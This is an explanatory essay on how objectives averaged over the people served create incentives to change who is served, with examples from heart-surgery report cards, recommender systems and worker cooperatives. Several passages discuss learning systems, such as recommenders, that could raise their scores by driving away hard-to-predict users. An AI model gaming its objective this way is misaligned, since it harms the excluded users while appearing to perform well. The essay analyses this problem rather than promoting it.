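# Objectives averaged over the people served, and the incentive to change who they are

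## What it means to average over the people served

Hospitals, schools, insurers and online platforms commonly measure their success as an average, such as deaths per hundred operations, the mean exam mark, the cost per member or the share of predictions about users that are correct. This average depends on how well each person fares and on which people are included. An organisation, or a computer program that adjusts itself to optimise the average, can therefore improve it by doing better for the people it serves or by changing who those people are.

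A hospital can lower its death rate for heart surgery by improving care or by changing which patients it treats. Suppose 100 patients need a bypass operation in a given year. Eighty are ordinary cases, of whom two die after surgery, and twenty are severely ill, of whom four die, so the death rate is 6%. If the surgeons improve their care of the severely ill so that only two of them die, the rate falls to 4%. If the hospital instead turns the severely ill away, the rate falls to 2.5% (two deaths in eighty), though nobody's care has improved. If six of the twenty then die because they didn't have the operation, deaths among the original 100 patients rise from six to eight, even though the published rate has fallen by more than half.

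These numbers are invented, but the pattern is recognised. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) studied the public "report cards" that New York and Pennsylvania used to publish death rates for bypass surgery. They point out that measured performance depends on providers' skill and effort and on their patients' characteristics. If surgeons operate on fewer sick patients, and sick patients gain more from the operation than healthier ones, the observed death rate can fall while deaths rise among all the people who would otherwise have had surgery.

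Some definitions help here. The served population is the set of people (or other beings) whose outcomes enter an objective at the time somebody computes it. An outcome is whatever number the objective records for one member: 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies, or a test mark, or a cost in dollars, or a level of well-being. Write uᵢ for the outcome of member i and n for the number of members. An averaged objective is the total of the outcomes divided by the number of members:

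A = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

A summed objective is the total with no division:

S = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ = n × A

Written this way, n and the list of members look like facts that somebody supplies in advance. In the hospital they are not, because a different admissions policy produces a different list. Let "optimiser" stand for whoever or whatever chooses actions so as to raise the objective, and let a be the action it chooses. The averaged objective is then

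A(a) = (total of uᵢ(a) over everyone on the list M(a)) / n(a)

where M(a) is the list of members that results from the action and n(a) is its length. People who set a target usually have only uᵢ(a) in mind, the effect of the action on each member. But the action also works through M(a) and n(a). A population-shaping incentive is a gain in the measured objective from changing who is in the served population, apart from any gain to its members. In the example, turning away the severely ill brings the hospital 3.5 percentage points of exactly this kind.

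A summed objective also depends on who is on the list, and the effect of changing the list depends on which outcome is scored as zero. If each survivor scores 1 and each death 0, the hospital's total drops from 94 to 78 when it turns twenty patients away. If each death scores −1 and each survivor 0, the total rises from −6 to −2, and it would reach its maximum of 0 if the hospital closed. The average ranks the two policies the same way under either scoring. So a sum over a changing population needs a meaningful zero, an outcome that neither adds to nor subtracts from the total.

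### How membership changes

The hospital in the example turned patients away. This is the most direct method and probably the easiest to notice, because those patients know they did not get what they asked for.

One way to change who is served is to cause existing members to leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a media outlet whose inflammatory articles appeal to readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. As the moderate readers leave, the outlet's recommendation software may appear to be performing better. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in a learning system's inputs, including its users, that the system's own outputs cause.

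A provider can also keep serving a person but relabel them so that they no longer count toward the average. The report cards covered only bypass surgery. In the published version of *Is more information better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found that after the report cards were introduced, hospitals offered fewer bypass operations to severely ill patients and used less effective therapies that the report cards left out. The hospital still treated the patients who moved to those therapies, but they could no longer affect its published rate for bypass surgery.

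The average also depends on when people are counted. Suppose a third of the pupils at a language school, most of them struggling, quit before the last week. The school can average the latest test scores of everyone who enrolled in the first week, or of everyone still enrolled in the last. The second average is higher, even though the choice of date doesn't affect who quits or how much anyone learns.

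Attracting different people is harder to object to, because it excludes nobody. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that Americans on Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65, can choose in place of the traditional public coverage. *Fitness Memberships and Favorable Selection in Medicare Advantage Plans* (Cooper and Trivedi, 2012) compared 11 plans that had added gym memberships in 2004 or 2005 with 11 matched plans that had not. Among new members of the plans with the gym benefit, 35.3% reported excellent or very good health, against 29.1% in the comparison group, according to KFF Health News' *Do Gym Memberships Help Medicare Advantage Plans Attract Healthy Seniors?* (2012). Healthier members tend to cost less, so a plan that attracts them can lower its average cost without running its services any better. Brookings (2025) reports that people who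 choose Medicare Advantage cost less to cover than people in traditional Medicare, even after the official adjustment for their characteristics, though gym memberships are only one possible influence. Payments to the plans follow average spending in traditional Medicare, so the plans benefit from the difference.

Finally, some decisions affect who comes to exist. Income per head is an objective averaged over a country's whole population, and a government can try to raise it by increasing production or by limiting the number of people. According to a paper in the series Asia Pacific Issues, defenders of China's one-child policy, which began in 1980 and was controversial from the start, insisted that continued population growth would have doomed the hope of raising per-capita income quickly. They treated n as something for the state to choose.

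### Incentives, behaviour and by-products

The fact that changing the members could improve a score does not mean that anybody will change them. Krueger and colleagues separate three claims that people often confuse. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour.

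The main example is a recommendation system scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The system can improve its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive the difficult ones away. This incentive can stay hidden if the learning algorithm is myopic, meaning that it adjusts to the immediate result of each recommendation and gets no information about who comes back later. If engineers add an outer procedure that compares several recommenders over a longer period and copies the best, the comparison includes effects on the user base, so it may reveal the incentive even though the scoring rule hasn't changed. Even then, the system may not act on the incentive, because it may be too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away, or because changing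 the interests of existing users may improve the score more.

Krueger and colleagues wrote these definitions for machine learning, but they carry over to institutions reasonably well. Once a state publishes raw death rates, any hospital whose severe cases die more often than its other patients has an incentive to turn them away, because doing so lowers its rate. The incentive is revealed if the staff, given time and good enough records, would come to act on it, and pursued if they do turn patients away. The definitions fit less neatly when a surgeon knows about the incentive but operates on everyone because she thinks it her duty, since no amount of further experience would lead her to follow it.

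Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. A calculation is enough to show that an incentive is present. Showing that an optimiser pursues it requires records of what the optimiser did and some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Observation is least able to establish whether an incentive is revealed because, as Krueger and colleagues note, a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive through limited capacity, too little training or chance. A recommender that has never driven anyone away may be unable to learn to do so, or it may not have learned yet.

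Membership can also change as a by-product, when no person or learning process aims at the change. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) considers a predictive model that its developers train once and never update. It assumes that groups who get accurate predictions grow as a share of users, while groups who get poor ones shrink. Suppose two groups start at equal size, and the model is right 90% of the time for one and 70% for the other. Average accuracy is 80%. When the better-served group has grown to three quarters of the users, average accuracy is 85%, although neither group gets better predictions than before. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that under these assumptions overall accuracy never ends up lower than it began. There is an incentive to lose the badly served group, in the sense that losing it raises the score, but the model no longer learns and so cannot discover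 or pursue that incentive.

Systems that do keep learning can produce the same effect without being trained to. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a speech recogniser trained to minimise its average error. Speakers with minority accents get more errors, some of them stop using it, and the next version has less of their speech to learn from. Each round of training takes the current users as given and minimises the average error over them.

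The process can also start with groups of nearly equal size. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, simulate a platform with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in the other. Members of the smaller group have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation and members of the larger group a 50% chance. Users who receive nothing leave, and the newcomers who replace them are more likely to belong to whichever group is already more common. The platform settles into a state in which the larger group dominates. The model is stylised, with only two groups and very simple rules, so it shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strong it is on any real platform.

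Improving a service can also change who uses it, and this by-product can make its score worse. Dranove and colleagues cite a finding that sick patients are more willing than others to pay and travel for a high-quality provider. A hospital that gets better at treating severe cases may therefore attract more of them, and its raw death rate may rise as a result.

How to prevent a change in membership depends on whether the change is an aim or a by-product. Krueger and colleagues write that a behaviour "may still occur incidentally" after the incentive for it is removed. For example, hiding the score from Saig and Rosenfeld's fixed model would not change which users stay. But the two cases can be very hard to tell apart from the figures. Insurers may have added gym memberships to attract healthy people, or because members of all kinds like them, and the health of the new members could look the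 same either way. "We can't look at why plans are doing this," Trivedi says in KFF Health News' *Gym Memberships In Medicare Advantage Plans Cater To Healthy Seniors*.

### Welfare and the number of people

Besides deaths, costs and correct predictions, an objective can use welfare, or well-being, which is how good or bad a person's life is for that person. If the outcome is welfare and the population served is everyone who will ever live, the objective amounts to a population axiology, a ranking of possible populations by goodness. These populations may differ in size and in who their members are. *Population axiology*, a survey by Greaves, gives two theories as the most obvious candidates: total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of their members' welfare, and average utilitarianism, or averagism, which ranks them by the mean.

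While the population stays fixed, the average A and the sum S rank outcomes the same way, because S is n times A. A doctor comparing two treatments for the same ten patients can use either. Greaves infers from this that a person can be quite certain about adding up well-being within a fixed population and still have no view on how to compare populations of different sizes. The average and the sum can rank outcomes differently only when n changes, so preferring one means taking a position on how the number of people matters. An extra life exactly at the existing mean makes the world no better on the average view, but makes it better on the total view whenever that life is worth living.

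Many decisions affect the size of a population, though few people decide it directly. Greaves's examples include whether to have another child, how to divide life-saving resources between young people who might still have children and old people who will not, how much to do to prevent climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can sustain, and whether to pay for condom distribution in developing countries.

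## Why an average and a sum reward opposite changes in membership

A little algebra shows exactly when an average and a sum disagree about a change in membership. Take n members with mean outcome m, so that their outcomes total nm. Suppose a newcomer with outcome v joins and nobody else's outcome changes. The new mean is (nm + v)/(n + 1), and subtracting the old mean leaves

change in the average when someone joins = (v − m)/(n + 1)

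The sum changes by v. If a member with outcome v leaves, the same steps give

change in the average when someone leaves = (m − v)/(n − 1)

and the sum changes by −v.

A newcomer raises the average if their outcome is above the current mean, and raises the sum if it is above zero. Consider four members with outcomes 10, 8, 6 and 2, whose sum is 26 and whose mean is 6.5. If a fifth person joins with an outcome of 3, the sum rises to 29 but the mean falls to 5.8. If the member with outcome 2 leaves instead, the mean rises to 8 but the sum falls to 24. An optimiser scored on the average therefore does better by refusing the newcomer and losing the member with outcome 2, while one scored on the sum does better by admitting the newcomer and keeping that member.

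The two rules disagree about a person exactly when v lies between zero and the mean. In the example this means anyone with an outcome between 0 and 6.5. A newcomer with an outcome of 7 would improve both measures, and a newcomer with an outcome of −1 would worsen both. The mean can also be negative, and then the disagreement runs the other way. Three members with outcomes −10, −6 and −2 have a sum of −18 and a mean of −6. Adding someone at −3 lowers the sum to −21 but lifts the mean to −5.25, so an averaged objective can favour bringing in a person whose outcome is bad, provided that the existing members are worse off still. (All of this assumes that the outcomes have a meaningful zero.)

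Removing a below-average member also raises the mean, which can leave members who were above it below it. Removing the member with outcome 2 raises the mean to 8, and then removing the member with outcome 6 raises it to 9. The member with outcome 8, who began above the mean, is now below it. An optimiser that maximised the average and could remove people freely would stop only when the best member was left, with an average of 10, whereas one that maximised the sum would keep all four.

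One departure barely changes the average of a large population, because the formula divides by n − 1, but the departure of a whole group can change it substantially. If k members with mean w leave, the average changes by k(m − w)/(n − k). For the hospital that turned away its twenty severe cases, m is the overall survival rate of 94% and w is the severe cases' rate of 80%, so the gain is 20 × 14/80 = 3.5 percentage points, as found earlier.

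### Side effects, full capacity and losses

The formulas assume that a newcomer changes nobody else's outcome. In practice, a disruptive pupil takes lesson time from classmates, and an extra user makes a messaging service more useful to the rest. Let e be the newcomer's total effect on the existing members. The sum then changes by v + e and the average by (v + e − m)/(n + 1), so the sum rises while the average falls when v + e lies between zero and the old mean, m. If the newcomer with outcome 3 improves each of the four existing members' outcomes by 1, the mean rises to 6.6 instead of falling to 5.8. If a newcomer has an outcome of 7 but lowers each of the others' outcomes by 2, the sum falls to 25 and the mean to 5, even though 7 was above the old mean.

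Limited capacity is a common case of harm to others, and it means that a summed objective can also reward selection. Suppose the service has only four places and all are taken. Replacing the member whose outcome is 2 with an applicant whose outcome would be 3 raises the sum to 27 and the mean to 6.75. When the number of members is fixed, the sum and the mean again rise and fall together, so both reward choosing the people who will have the best outcomes. Switching from an average to a sum gives a service with empty places an incentive to fill them, but it doesn't remove a full service's incentive to select.

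If time or money is scarce, rather than places, the sum favours people who gain a lot relative to what they use. Suppose a clinic has 40 hours of staff time and a long waiting list. Some patients would gain 10 each from two hours of treatment, and others would gain 6 each from one hour. Treating twenty patients from the first group gives an average of 10 and a total of 200, while treating forty from the second gives an average of 6 and a total of 240. The sum therefore favours treating the second group, even though each patient in it gains less.

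A sum rewards losing people when it counts something bad, such as errors, deaths or costs, and the aim is to make it small. Suppose four users of a program suffer 1, 3, 4 and 8 errors, a total of 16 and a mean of 4. If the user with 8 errors leaves, the total falls to 8 and the mean to about 2.7. If the user with 1 error leaves instead, the mean rises to 5, but the total still falls, to 15. As long as nobody's loss is below zero, no departure can raise the total, so the hospital scored on its total deaths would do best by closing. A designer who replaces average error with total error to protect the users with the most errors therefore still rewards losing them, and also rewards losing every other user who has any errors.

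One solution is to give the service a fixed credit for each person it serves and subtract that person's errors. With a credit of 10, users with 1, 3, 4 and 8 errors count as 9, 7, 6 and 2, so losing any of them lowers the sum. With a credit of 5, the user with 8 errors counts as −3, so the sum rises when that user leaves. The size of the credit determines which users are worth serving, so somebody has to justify it.

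### The firm that maximises income per worker

Economists worked through the same arithmetic when they studied worker-controlled firms. In Yugoslavia, workers elected councils that chose and supervised their companies' managers. In a 1958 paper, reprinted as Ward (1977), *The Firm in Illyria*, Benjamin Ward asked how such a firm would respond to market prices. According to Putterman (2006), *Labor-Managed Firms*, Ward's best-known result holds when labour is the only variable input and workers share net revenue equally. The firm chooses the size that maximises income per remaining worker, without concern for any it has to expel. In this example, the membership is the served population and income per member is an averaged objective.

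An invented example shows what follows. Let L be the number of members and p the price of the product. Output is 20√L, so each extra member adds less than the one before, and revenue is 20p√L. The firm also pays a fixed cost of 40, for rent, say. Income per member is

y = (20p√L − 40) / L

Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero gives L = 16/p². At a price of 1, the best membership is 16 and each member receives 2.5. At a price of 2, the best membership is 4 and each receives 10.

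If all sixteen had stayed when the price doubled, each would have received 7.5, since revenue of 160 less the fixed cost of 40 leaves 120 to share. The better price therefore accounts for the rise from 2.5 to 7.5. The further rise to 10 comes from expelling twelve people, which is the effect of the population-shaping incentive. Expelling them cuts the total to be shared from 120 to 40. If the twelve find other work at 2.5, each loses 5, or 60 altogether, while the four who remain gain 10 between them.

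Members of this firm share income equally, so nobody earns less than the average, but a member can still lower the average through the side effect e. With sixteen members and a price of 2, the sixteenth adds about 5.1 to revenue and receives 7.5, and the difference comes out of the other members' shares. In the formula, v + e is about 5.1, which is between zero and the mean, so expelling the sixteenth member would raise the average but lower the sum.

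A *higher* price leads to *fewer* members because of the fixed cost. Extra members spread the 40 more thinly, but they also reduce revenue per head. Doubling the price doubles that reduction but doesn't change the saving on the fixed cost, so a smaller group now does best. For the same reason, a higher fixed cost increases the best membership. At a price of 1, raising the fixed cost from 40 to 60 increases the best membership from 16 to 36, though each member then gets only about 1.7. Putterman calls this "an added oddity" of the model.

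A conventional, profit-maximising firm with the same technology and a wage of 2.5 hires until the last worker adds only 2.5 to revenue, which happens at L = 16p².

| | Price of 1 | Price of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm maximising income per member | 16 members, output 80 | 4 members, output 40 |
| Firm maximising profit at a wage of 2.5 | 16 workers, output 80 | 64 workers, output 160 |

The conventional firm's profit is revenue minus 40 minus 2.5L. This is also the total that members of a worker-run firm would gain over working elsewhere at a wage of 2.5. A worker-run firm that maximised this total would therefore also grow to 64 workers. Ward's firm shrinks because its objective is divided by L, not because workers control it.

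An industry made up of Ward's firms would produce less when customers wanted more. Putterman explains that it would also leave workers in the wrong places, because a firm where an extra worker would add a lot has no reason to accept one from a firm where that worker adds little. In the example, moving one member from a sixteen-member firm facing a price of 1 to a four-member firm facing a price of 2 would reduce revenue at the first by about 2.5 and increase it at the second by about 9.4. The four members would still refuse, because each member's income would fall from 10 to 9.9.

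### Why the firm might not shrink

Much of the later theory asks what could prevent this. One answer is that new firms enter. The twelve expelled members could set up three firms of four, each paying its own fixed cost of 40 and earning 10 per member. More firms would enter as long as members earned more than the 2.5 available elsewhere, and their output would lower the price until it returned to 1, with sixteen members in each firm. Putterman credits Jacques Drèze with the general result that worker-run and conventional firms behave identically in equilibrium once the number of firms and all their inputs can vary. Entry solves the problem only if the excluded people can build something as good as what they lost, which workers may manage but patients turned away by a hospital probably can't.

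Another answer is that members will not vote to expel one another, perhaps because each is equally likely to be expelled. Suppose the sixteen draw lots to decide which four stay. Each has a one in four chance of receiving 10 and a three in four chance of having to find other work at 2.5, for an average of 4.4. If everyone stays, each receives 7.5 for certain, so all sixteen should vote against the lottery.

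This protection is weaker than it looks, because it depends on nobody knowing who would be expelled. If the firm dismissed its newest members first, the nine longest-serving could outvote the other seven, expel them and raise their own income to about 8.9. Five of the nine could then expel the remaining four and receive 9.9, though members who foresaw this second expulsion might refuse to support the first. The protection also doesn't cover outsiders. A seventeenth member would reduce everyone's income from 7.5 to about 7.3, so even members who would never expel a colleague have a reason not to admit a new one.

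Putterman lists several other ways the prediction can weaken or reverse. A firm can respond to a higher price by buying more materials, lengthening working hours or moving people between products. Evsey Domar pointed out that the supply of willing workers also matters, because a firm that cannot attract enough members when the price is low may grow when a higher price lets it offer them more. In *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (2006), Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi likewise note that the model no longer clearly predicts how price affects employment once output depends on inputs other than labour.

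The incentive changes if people can buy and sell membership. A seventeenth member would add about 4.9 to the firm's revenue, so someone who earns 2.5 elsewhere could join, compensate the existing members for their smaller shares, and still earn more than 2.5. Admitting people for a fee would remain worthwhile up to the sixty-fourth member. Several economists have proved versions of this, but Putterman reports that such markets are rare and work imperfectly. Pencavel and colleagues found that Italy had no free market in memberships, because the law set minimum and maximum contributions for new members and people who left normally got back what they had put in.

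A firm can also reduce its membership without reducing its workforce, by replacing retiring members with hired employees. This resembles the relabelling described earlier. Suppose the firm in the example has 64 workers at a price of 2 and pays non-members 2.5. With sixteen members, each receives 10. With four, each receives 32.5, and a single member would receive 122.5 and would in effect be an ordinary owner. Putterman reports that few cooperatives follow precisely this path, though workers at some, including some American plywood companies, sold the firm to private owners and became their employees.

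### What worker cooperatives do

Worker cooperatives give some evidence on whether organisations act on this incentive. They are an imperfect test, because researchers can't assume that a cooperative tries to maximise income per member. But prices change for reasons outside the firm, and Ward's model predicts how membership should change in response.

*The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (Craig and Pencavel, 1992) provides the most direct test, using data on plywood mills in Washington State. The data cover 41 mills (11 cooperatives, 21 unionised mills and 9 conventional mills without a union) in even-numbered years from 1968 to 1986, with 200 observations. The setting is close to Ward's assumptions, since the cooperatives paid nearly all their workers the same hourly rate and no mill was large enough to influence the price of plywood. For each type of mill, Craig and Pencavel estimated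 how pay, hours, employment and output moved with the price of plywood, controlling for the price of timber and for lasting differences between mills.

| Estimated effect of a 10% rise in the plywood price | Cooperatives | Unionised mills |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | +9.4% | +1.9% |
| Hours per worker | −0.1% | +3.7% |
| Employment | +0.3% | +7.0% |
| Output | +9.1% | +18.2% |

In the invented example, membership would fall by about 17% after a 10% rise in price. At the mills, by contrast, the estimate for employment is close to zero, and its margin of error includes a fall of two or three per cent but not a large one. Output rose, though less than at the unionised mills, and Putterman reports that Craig and Pencavel firmly rejected the hypothesis that a higher price leads cooperatives to produce less. The estimates for conventional non-union mills are too imprecise to add much.

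The plywood cooperatives did not expel members when times were good, but they hardly took anyone on either. Members may have been unwilling to dismiss colleagues and also unwilling to share with newcomers. Or they may have valued steady jobs and let their pay rise and fall with the market. The employment figures fit both explanations, but only the first involves keeping people out to protect the average.

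Evidence from other countries doesn't show the predicted fall either. Putterman reports that Chinese collective farms increased their output when the government raised the prices it set. Some economists argued that Yugoslav firms were reluctant to take on new workers, which would fit Ward's model. But Putterman knows of no evidence that those firms were unable to respond to a better market by changing hours or moving workers between tasks.

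Pencavel and colleagues used a much larger sample, Italian records from 1982 to 1994 covering about 2,000 cooperatives and more than 150,000 conventional workplaces. When a firm's sales were 10% above their trend, employment was 2.65% higher in cooperatives and 3.83% higher in conventional firms. Wages rose by about 1% in cooperatives and by 0.3% to 0.5% in conventional firms. Cooperatives again seem to adjust pay more and employment less. But sales are a weaker test of Ward's prediction than the plywood price, because they depend partly on how many people the firm employs. Ward's firm in the example has revenue of 80 at both prices, so a researcher who saw only its sales would miss the price rise.

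Pencavel and colleagues also used the Italian data to test the odder prediction, that higher fixed costs lead a cooperative to take on members. They measured fixed costs by payments on long-term debt and found almost no relation with employment. They write that it would take "a generous reading" of their results to find support for the prediction, though they suspect that debt payments are a poor measure of fixed costs. The median cooperative in their sample had 153 workers in 1994, compared with 72 in the median conventional firm, but this comparison does not adjust for differences in industry.

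If cooperatives don't maximise income per member, they may value it alongside the number of members, an objective somewhere between the average and the sum. Burdín and Dean (2008), in *Los objetivos de una empresa gestionada por sus trabajadores*, directly estimated the weight cooperatives give to each, using data on every worker cooperative in 31 sectors of the Uruguayan economy. They concluded that cooperatives pursue a mixture of income per worker and employment, and returned to the question in *Revisiting the objectives of worker-managed firms* (2012). Delbono (2023), in *What do cooperative firms maximise if at all*, similarly reports a mixture of employment and profits, with employment counting for more during downturns and stagnation.

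The newest evidence comes from conventional firms that became worker-owned. *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2025) compared 26 Italian firms that their employees had bought with 92 similar firms that restructured but kept conventional owners. Employment in the worker-owned firms dropped by about 35% relative to the others and recovered within two or three years. Benveniste attributes the drop to people choosing to leave, because joining a buyout is risky and may require them to put in their unemployment benefits. He infers this from the circumstances, including reports from a cooperative association that such firms very rarely lay off former employees. If he is right, the drop is not the shrinkage that Ward predicted.

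The pattern of departures fits his explanation better than Ward's. The people who left the worker-owned firms had earned more beforehand than those who left the comparison firms, and pay fell most at the top of the scale after a buyout. A firm trying to raise its remaining members' average income would try to keep its most productive members, who are often the best paid. It seems more likely that higher earners left because they expected to do better elsewhere. If so, the change in membership was a by-product of how the firms shared their income.

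Uruguayan records let researchers compare cooperative members with employees who have no vote. Burdín and Dean (2009), in *New evidence on wages and employment in worker cooperatives*, followed all the country's registered cooperatives from April 1996 to December 2005 and found that the net employment of both groups responded little to prices. But net figures can hide a lot of hiring and firing. Alves, Burdin and Dean (2016), in *Workplace democracy and job flows*, extended the records to July 2009 and counted the jobs each firm created and destroyed every month. In conventional firms, job creation and job destruction were each about 4% of existing jobs, and in cooperatives less than half that. Only members' jobs were more stable, however. Cooperatives created and destroyed hired employees' jobs even faster than conventional firms did.

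The average in Ward's model excludes these hired employees, so firing them does not raise it by selection. Still, the contrast suggests that members kept their jobs because they had a say in who went, not because cooperatives are unable or unwilling to cut jobs. Like a cooperative's members, a hospital's patients and a website's users count toward the average, but they usually have no vote on who stays.

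## Surgeons and cardiologists who are graded on death rates

Most of the evidence on how patients fare when averages are published comes from the treatment of heart disease. From 1986 to 1993 the US federal government published hospitals' death rates, including those for coronary bypass surgery, which uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood past a blocked heart artery. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) reports that hospitals complained the figures made too little allowance for how ill their patients were. New York's health commissioner, David Axelrod, was worried about high death rates at some of the state's hospitals, but his advisers knew that raw rates were a poor guide. In 1989 the state began to record every bypass patient's condition before the operation and whether the patient survived.

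New York published its first report card on bypass surgery in December 1990. It gave each hospital's raw death rate and a risk-adjusted rate, which takes into account how many deaths would be expected given the patients' recorded condition. The newspaper Newsday sued the state for the figures on individual providers, and rates for named surgeons followed, in 1991 according to Shahian and colleagues and in 1992 according to Dranove and colleagues. Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. New Jersey, Massachusetts and California later started their own bypass report cards.

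States next began publishing death rates for angioplasty, in which a cardiologist passes a thin tube, or catheter, through a blood vessel to a blocked artery and opens the artery from inside. Doctors now usually call the procedure percutaneous coronary intervention, or PCI. Cardiovascular Business reports that New York was the first state to publish these rates, in 1992, and that Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington were among those that followed.

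The worry that such figures would put doctors off difficult cases is much older. In 1913 Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who campaigned for hospitals to publish their results, asked whether surgeons who thought too much about mortality would stop attempting "desperate operations". His example was removing a cancerous stomach. He thought even a 50% death rate was justifiable, but that few surgeons in private practice had a strong enough reputation to withstand it.

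### A patient's outcome and the benefit of treatment

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients a year, each with a 2% risk of death with the operation and a 6% risk without it. Another patient then arrives whose risk is 20% with the operation and 50% without. She would benefit most from surgery, which would lower her risk by 30 percentage points, compared with 4 points for each of the others. But accepting her would raise the surgeon's expected death rate from 2.0% to about 2.2%, or 2.2 deaths in 101 operations.

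The rate rises because it records her outcome after the operation. It does not measure the benefit of treatment, which is the difference between her outcomes with and without the operation. Her 50% risk without surgery is not used in the calculation, so the rate would rise by just as much if that risk were 20%, and the operation did nothing for her, or 10%, and the operation put her in more danger. Operating on a man whose risk is 0.5% with or without surgery would lower the expected rate slightly, though he doesn't need the operation. A surgeon who wanted the lowest possible rate would therefore operate on him and refuse her.

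Counting lives saved would fix this example. Accepting the woman saves 0.3 of a life on average, and operating on the man saves none. But nobody can observe this benefit directly, because each patient either has the operation or doesn't. Averaging the benefit instead of adding it up would also still reward turning some patients away. The average is 4 percentage points before the woman joins and about 4.3 afterwards, so a surgeon graded on it would accept her, but could then improve the grade by turning away the ordinary patients, who also gain from surgery.

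Risk adjustment is supposed to protect the surgeon who accepts her: if the state correctly predicts a 20% risk, her case should not worsen the surgeon's adjusted result on average. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why a surgeon might still refuse. First, the surgeon may see signs of illness that the state's records omit. Second, a weak surgeon may do almost as well as a good one on healthy patients but much worse on sick ones, and can hide the difference by treating only healthy patients. Third, surgeons may fear bad luck. In the example, the expected death rate is about 2% if the woman survives and 3% if she dies, and a surgeon who dreads being at the bottom of a published list may not want to take a 20% chance of the higher rate.

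### Counting everyone who had a heart attack

Surgeons usually plan bypass operations in advance and can decline them, so a study of whether report cards helped patients needs a group that surgeons can't select. Dranove and colleagues chose elderly Medicare patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Because a heart attack is an emergency, patients almost always enter the hospital where they first arrive, so a report card on bypass surgery should hardly affect who is in the group. About 16% of the elderly heart-attack patients in 1994 had a bypass within a year, so the report cards were relevant to their care.

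The data covered nearly 1.8 million heart-attack patients and almost 970,000 bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. Surgeons across the country were operating on more people and on healthier people then. The researchers therefore compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in all other states over the same period, and then with the change in Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey alone. They judged how ill patients had been beforehand partly by what hospitals had spent on them in the previous year.

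| Change from 1990 to 1994 in average hospital spending during the year before admission | All heart-attack patients | All bypass patients |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | +8.5% | −7.0% |
| All other states | +9.4% | +0.1% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | +8.6% | −1.6% |

The health of heart-attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass surgery in the two report-card states went to healthier patients than before. Dranove and colleagues estimate that report cards reduced the average severity of illness among bypass patients by 4% to 5%, after controlling for hospital type and lasting differences between states.

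The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, but all of the increase was among people who had not been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. Among the sicker patients, who had been in hospital that year, the bypass rate barely changed in the main comparison and fell by about one point in the comparison with the three nearby states. Their angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points, from a base of 8.8%, so cardiologists were not making up for the missing surgery with angioplasty. Treatment also came later, with fewer patients having either procedure within a day of admission.

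Hospital spending in the year after a heart attack rose by about 4%, although the increase was not statistically significant in the comparison with nearby states. Healthier patients benefited little, with a slight fall in readmissions for heart failure. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by just over two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and second heart attacks rose by roughly half a point, from a base of 5.5%. Deaths within a year rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and showed no clear change in the other. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

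They then repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, and the report cards appeared to reduce deaths within a year by about one percentage point. Among all heart-attack patients, deaths had if anything risen by nearly half a point. Both analyses used the same years, states and method, so the apparent effect reversed only because different patients were counted.

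The study is limited because only two states had these report cards and its data cover at most four years of them. It measures illness by patients' hospital spending in the previous year, which Shahian and colleagues call "idiosyncratic". The measure is crude, since about 70% of the heart-attack patients had no such spending, but a hospital cannot make its patients look sicker by changing the previous year's bills.

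The estimated size of the harm is harder to accept. In the main comparison, readmissions for heart failure among sicker patients rose by more than the use of bypass and angioplasty fell, so missed procedures could not explain the whole increase even if each had led to a readmission. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and a general caution about invasive treatment caused the rest of the increase, but they did not observe all the changes in care that this explanation requires.

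### The dispute over bypass surgery

If New York's surgeons were refusing patients, some of those patients should have appeared in other states. In *Outmigration for Coronary Bypass Surgery in an Era of Public Dissemination of Clinical Outcomes* (1996), Omoigui and colleagues looked for them at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, which operated on 482 New Yorkers between 1989 and 1993. 44% of them had already had open-heart surgery, compared with 21.5% of the clinic's Ohio patients, and 5.2% died, compared with 2.9%. The difference in deaths had not been apparent from 1980 to 1988. The clinic also received more New Yorkers each year, about 96 compared with about 61 before 1989.

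Mark Chassin, who had helped design New York's programme, and his colleagues disputed this interpretation. The first report card came out at the end of 1990, so the period Omoigui treated as after public reporting included two years before it. The 482 patients were only 0.65% of the New Yorkers who had bypass surgery in those years, and many New York doctors had long been sending patients to Cleveland.

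In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) used statewide Medicare records to find that the share of elderly bypass patients who left New York for the operation fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. This is better evidence about migration than a single clinic's experience, but it can't show whether surgeons refused people who then had no operation anywhere.

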